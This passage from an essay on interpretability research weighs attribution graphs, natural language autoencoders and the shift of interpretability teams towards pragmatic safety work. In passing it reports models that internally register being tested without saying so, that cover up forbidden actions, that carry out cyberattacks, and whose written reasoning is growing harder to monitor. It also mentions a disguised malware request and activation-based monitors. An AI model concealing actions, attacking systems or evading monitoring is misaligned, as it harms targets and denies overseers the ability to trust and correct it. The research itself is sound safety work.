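Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they reported only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their most consistent finding was that the model's computation is complicated even in simple contexts, and they thought a faithful description would require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

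Several separate problems explain the low figure. The first is that the features miss some of the model's activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues call this unexplained part "dark matter". When a user disguised a request for malware with jumbled capitals and spelling, error nodes, which represent the unexplained activity, made up almost all of the relevant part of the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

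The method also takes the attention patterns as given. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after the letter B. It did not explain how the model had picked out 1945. The same thing happened with a much easier prompt that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The graph linked the two Sallys but did not show the rule of finding the previous "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Researchers had already worked out this rule in very small models.

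Some features are too narrow to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders made this worse because they divided the cases more finely. An account that reproduces more of the model may therefore be harder to summarise, as Lin and colleagues also found with their chess features.

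Finally, the transcoder may reproduce the model's activations through steps the model doesn't use. For a puzzle about capitals, a version with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many steps. The cross-layer version reduced this to a much shorter path, which makes the graph easier to read but less accurate if the model itself goes back and forth. When the researchers altered activations in the substitute and in the real model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, then diverged.

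These are limits of one method, and its inventors expected better methods to replace it. The figure of a quarter is also a rough personal judgement about prompts the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude people understand.

### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs require an expert to label and connect the features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the outputs of the older tools "don't speak for themselves". Newer tools give their results in ordinary language. In December 2025 Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher can ask what a pattern of activations represents instead of working it out from examples.

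The natural language autoencoder came in May 2026. It keeps the basic idea of the sparse autoencoder but uses a written description where the older tool has a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $V$ the copy that writes and $R$ the copy that rebuilds, training tries to make

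$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The only information that reaches the second copy is in the text, so a description that leaves out what matters will lead to a poor reconstruction.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. They revealed details that the model could infer from the conversation, such as a user's occupation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to look for problems and found cases where the model's activations represented the conversation as a test but its replies didn't mention one. The auditors confirmed these findings with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents that could use the method did better than those that couldn't.

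The descriptions can also be false. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description might name the right topic but invent a detail, such as by turning a surgeon in Lyon into a nurse in Paris, and still help the second copy rebuild most of the activation. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that the descriptions contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so an auditor should check even recurring themes. Interventions provide stronger evidence. In some cases, Anthropic's researchers edited a description and fed the change back into the model, and its output changed accordingly.

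This makes the descriptions more trustworthy than Claude's story about carrying the one. Claude could tell that story without any access to the computation, whereas the autoencoder's text has to contain information about actual activations. But the text describes what the model represents at one moment, and the coding argument requires the rule that leads from one moment to the next. A description might show that the model represents a sum near 92 without explaining how the model reached it. The autoencoder is also a large language model, so people can't fully explain it either.

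A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts out of a model's middle layers by estimating how the activations there affect its output. It needs only one table of numbers per layer, so it avoids the risk of a second language model introducing false content. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, partly by discarding noisy data. The lens produces words rather than the sentences an autoencoder produces. Like the autoencoder, it shows what a model represents without showing how the model computes.

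### The dispute over full explanation

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. Neel Nanda, who had earlier led the work that decoded how a network does modular addition, co-wrote the announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now choose problems that matter for making powerful AI safe, use whatever method works, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, which can be investigated without a complete account of the model.

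The pragmatic approach is attractive because its progress can be measured. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying can compare several tools on known lies and keep the best, but there is no comparable test for progress towards understanding everything in the model. However, a tool that works on known lies may fail on a kind that nobody included in the test. People who had decoded the mechanism would be better placed to foresee that failure.

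In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for returning to the ambitious goal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the argument at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in large models have one central meaning that people can find if they look hard enough. A famous neuron in an image model had seemed to respond to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at its images again and decided it responds to a V shape. Another neuron, in a language model, responded to "pr", to strings of code from web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed words containing "pr".

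Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is roughly one direction, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. On this view, explaining a model is like solving a crossword, because each neuron that people identify narrows down what its neighbours can mean. Understanding the whole network could then be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, as the pragmatic approach often tries to do.

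Some staff at OpenAI greeted this as a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers thought it was good but ordinary work. Mowshowitz takes a position between these views, and points out that the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7% that people set beside it. The result fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that ordinary neurons are a good starting point for tracing circuits. But the interpretations could be wishful, since a patient person can find a common theme in many unrelated things. A fair test would check whether the theme predicts when the neuron responds to new text.

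If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, people would have a dictionary of millions of neurons and their meanings. One of these neurons tracks the righteous feeling when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. The dictionary wouldn't explain how the neurons combine to produce a reply, but it would be evidence against the idea that training scatters each concept beyond recovery.

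On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

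Much of Lindsey's reasoning concerns urgency. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. People have long been able to learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

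### Progress or retreat

One reading of these changes is that people are steadily making large models less opaque. Researchers can now find an intermediate step in a system nobody designed to be readable, alter it, and often get the answer they expect. Monitors built on this knowledge are already in use. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) compares the situation to the steam engine, which people built and ran long before thermodynamics explained how it worked. On this reading, the teams changed their priorities because partial explanations had become useful enough to apply.

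A defender of the coding argument will see the same events as a retreat. Two leading teams with full access to their own models spent years trying to explain them and then stopped making that their goal. Their clearest success was explaining how a model does addition, which any programmer can write in one line, but they have not explained how it holds a conversation, which nobody can program. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic and one of the founders of the field, has said that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional.

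The coding argument only partly predicts where the method succeeds and fails. The method ignores how attention patterns form, so it failed on "Aunt Sally", although the rule is trivial to program. It did explain part of how Claude wrote a rhyming poem, although nobody would know how to write a program that composes poems as well as Claude does. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So at least some of the remaining opacity comes from the method's limits.

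Lindsey's update is also weak evidence about what is possible, since a team may postpone a goal because other work has become more urgent. The admission that a complete account has proven difficult is stronger evidence. It supports Sutton's view that anything able to handle the world has enormously complicated contents, and it suggests that nobody will survey a model like Claude as a whole. People may still be able to look up the part they need, as in a telephone directory, but whether they can do so reliably is the harder question.

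Researchers could get better evidence by writing down what a mechanism implies for new prompts, including the mistakes the model should make, before running the model on them. They could then compare their predictions with those of people who had seen only the model's past answers. If knowing the mechanism made predictions much more accurate across many kinds of task, the model would be becoming transparent in the coding argument's sense. If it helped only with arithmetic and other tasks that people can program, the coding argument would look much stronger.

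Another test would measure how the length of an explanation grows with its accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in the 18-layer model with 10 million features, and the substitute predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding the easiest cases and those the original got wrong. Researchers could repeat this with written descriptions instead of the features, to see how much of the model's ability the descriptions capture. If a modest number of descriptions recovered most of it, the opacity would have come from poor tools. If each small gain required many more descriptions, each as narrow as the features for "during", the learned rule would really be a list. So far, larger transcoders have reproduced the models more accurately, but their features have also become more specific, as either reading would lead us to expect.
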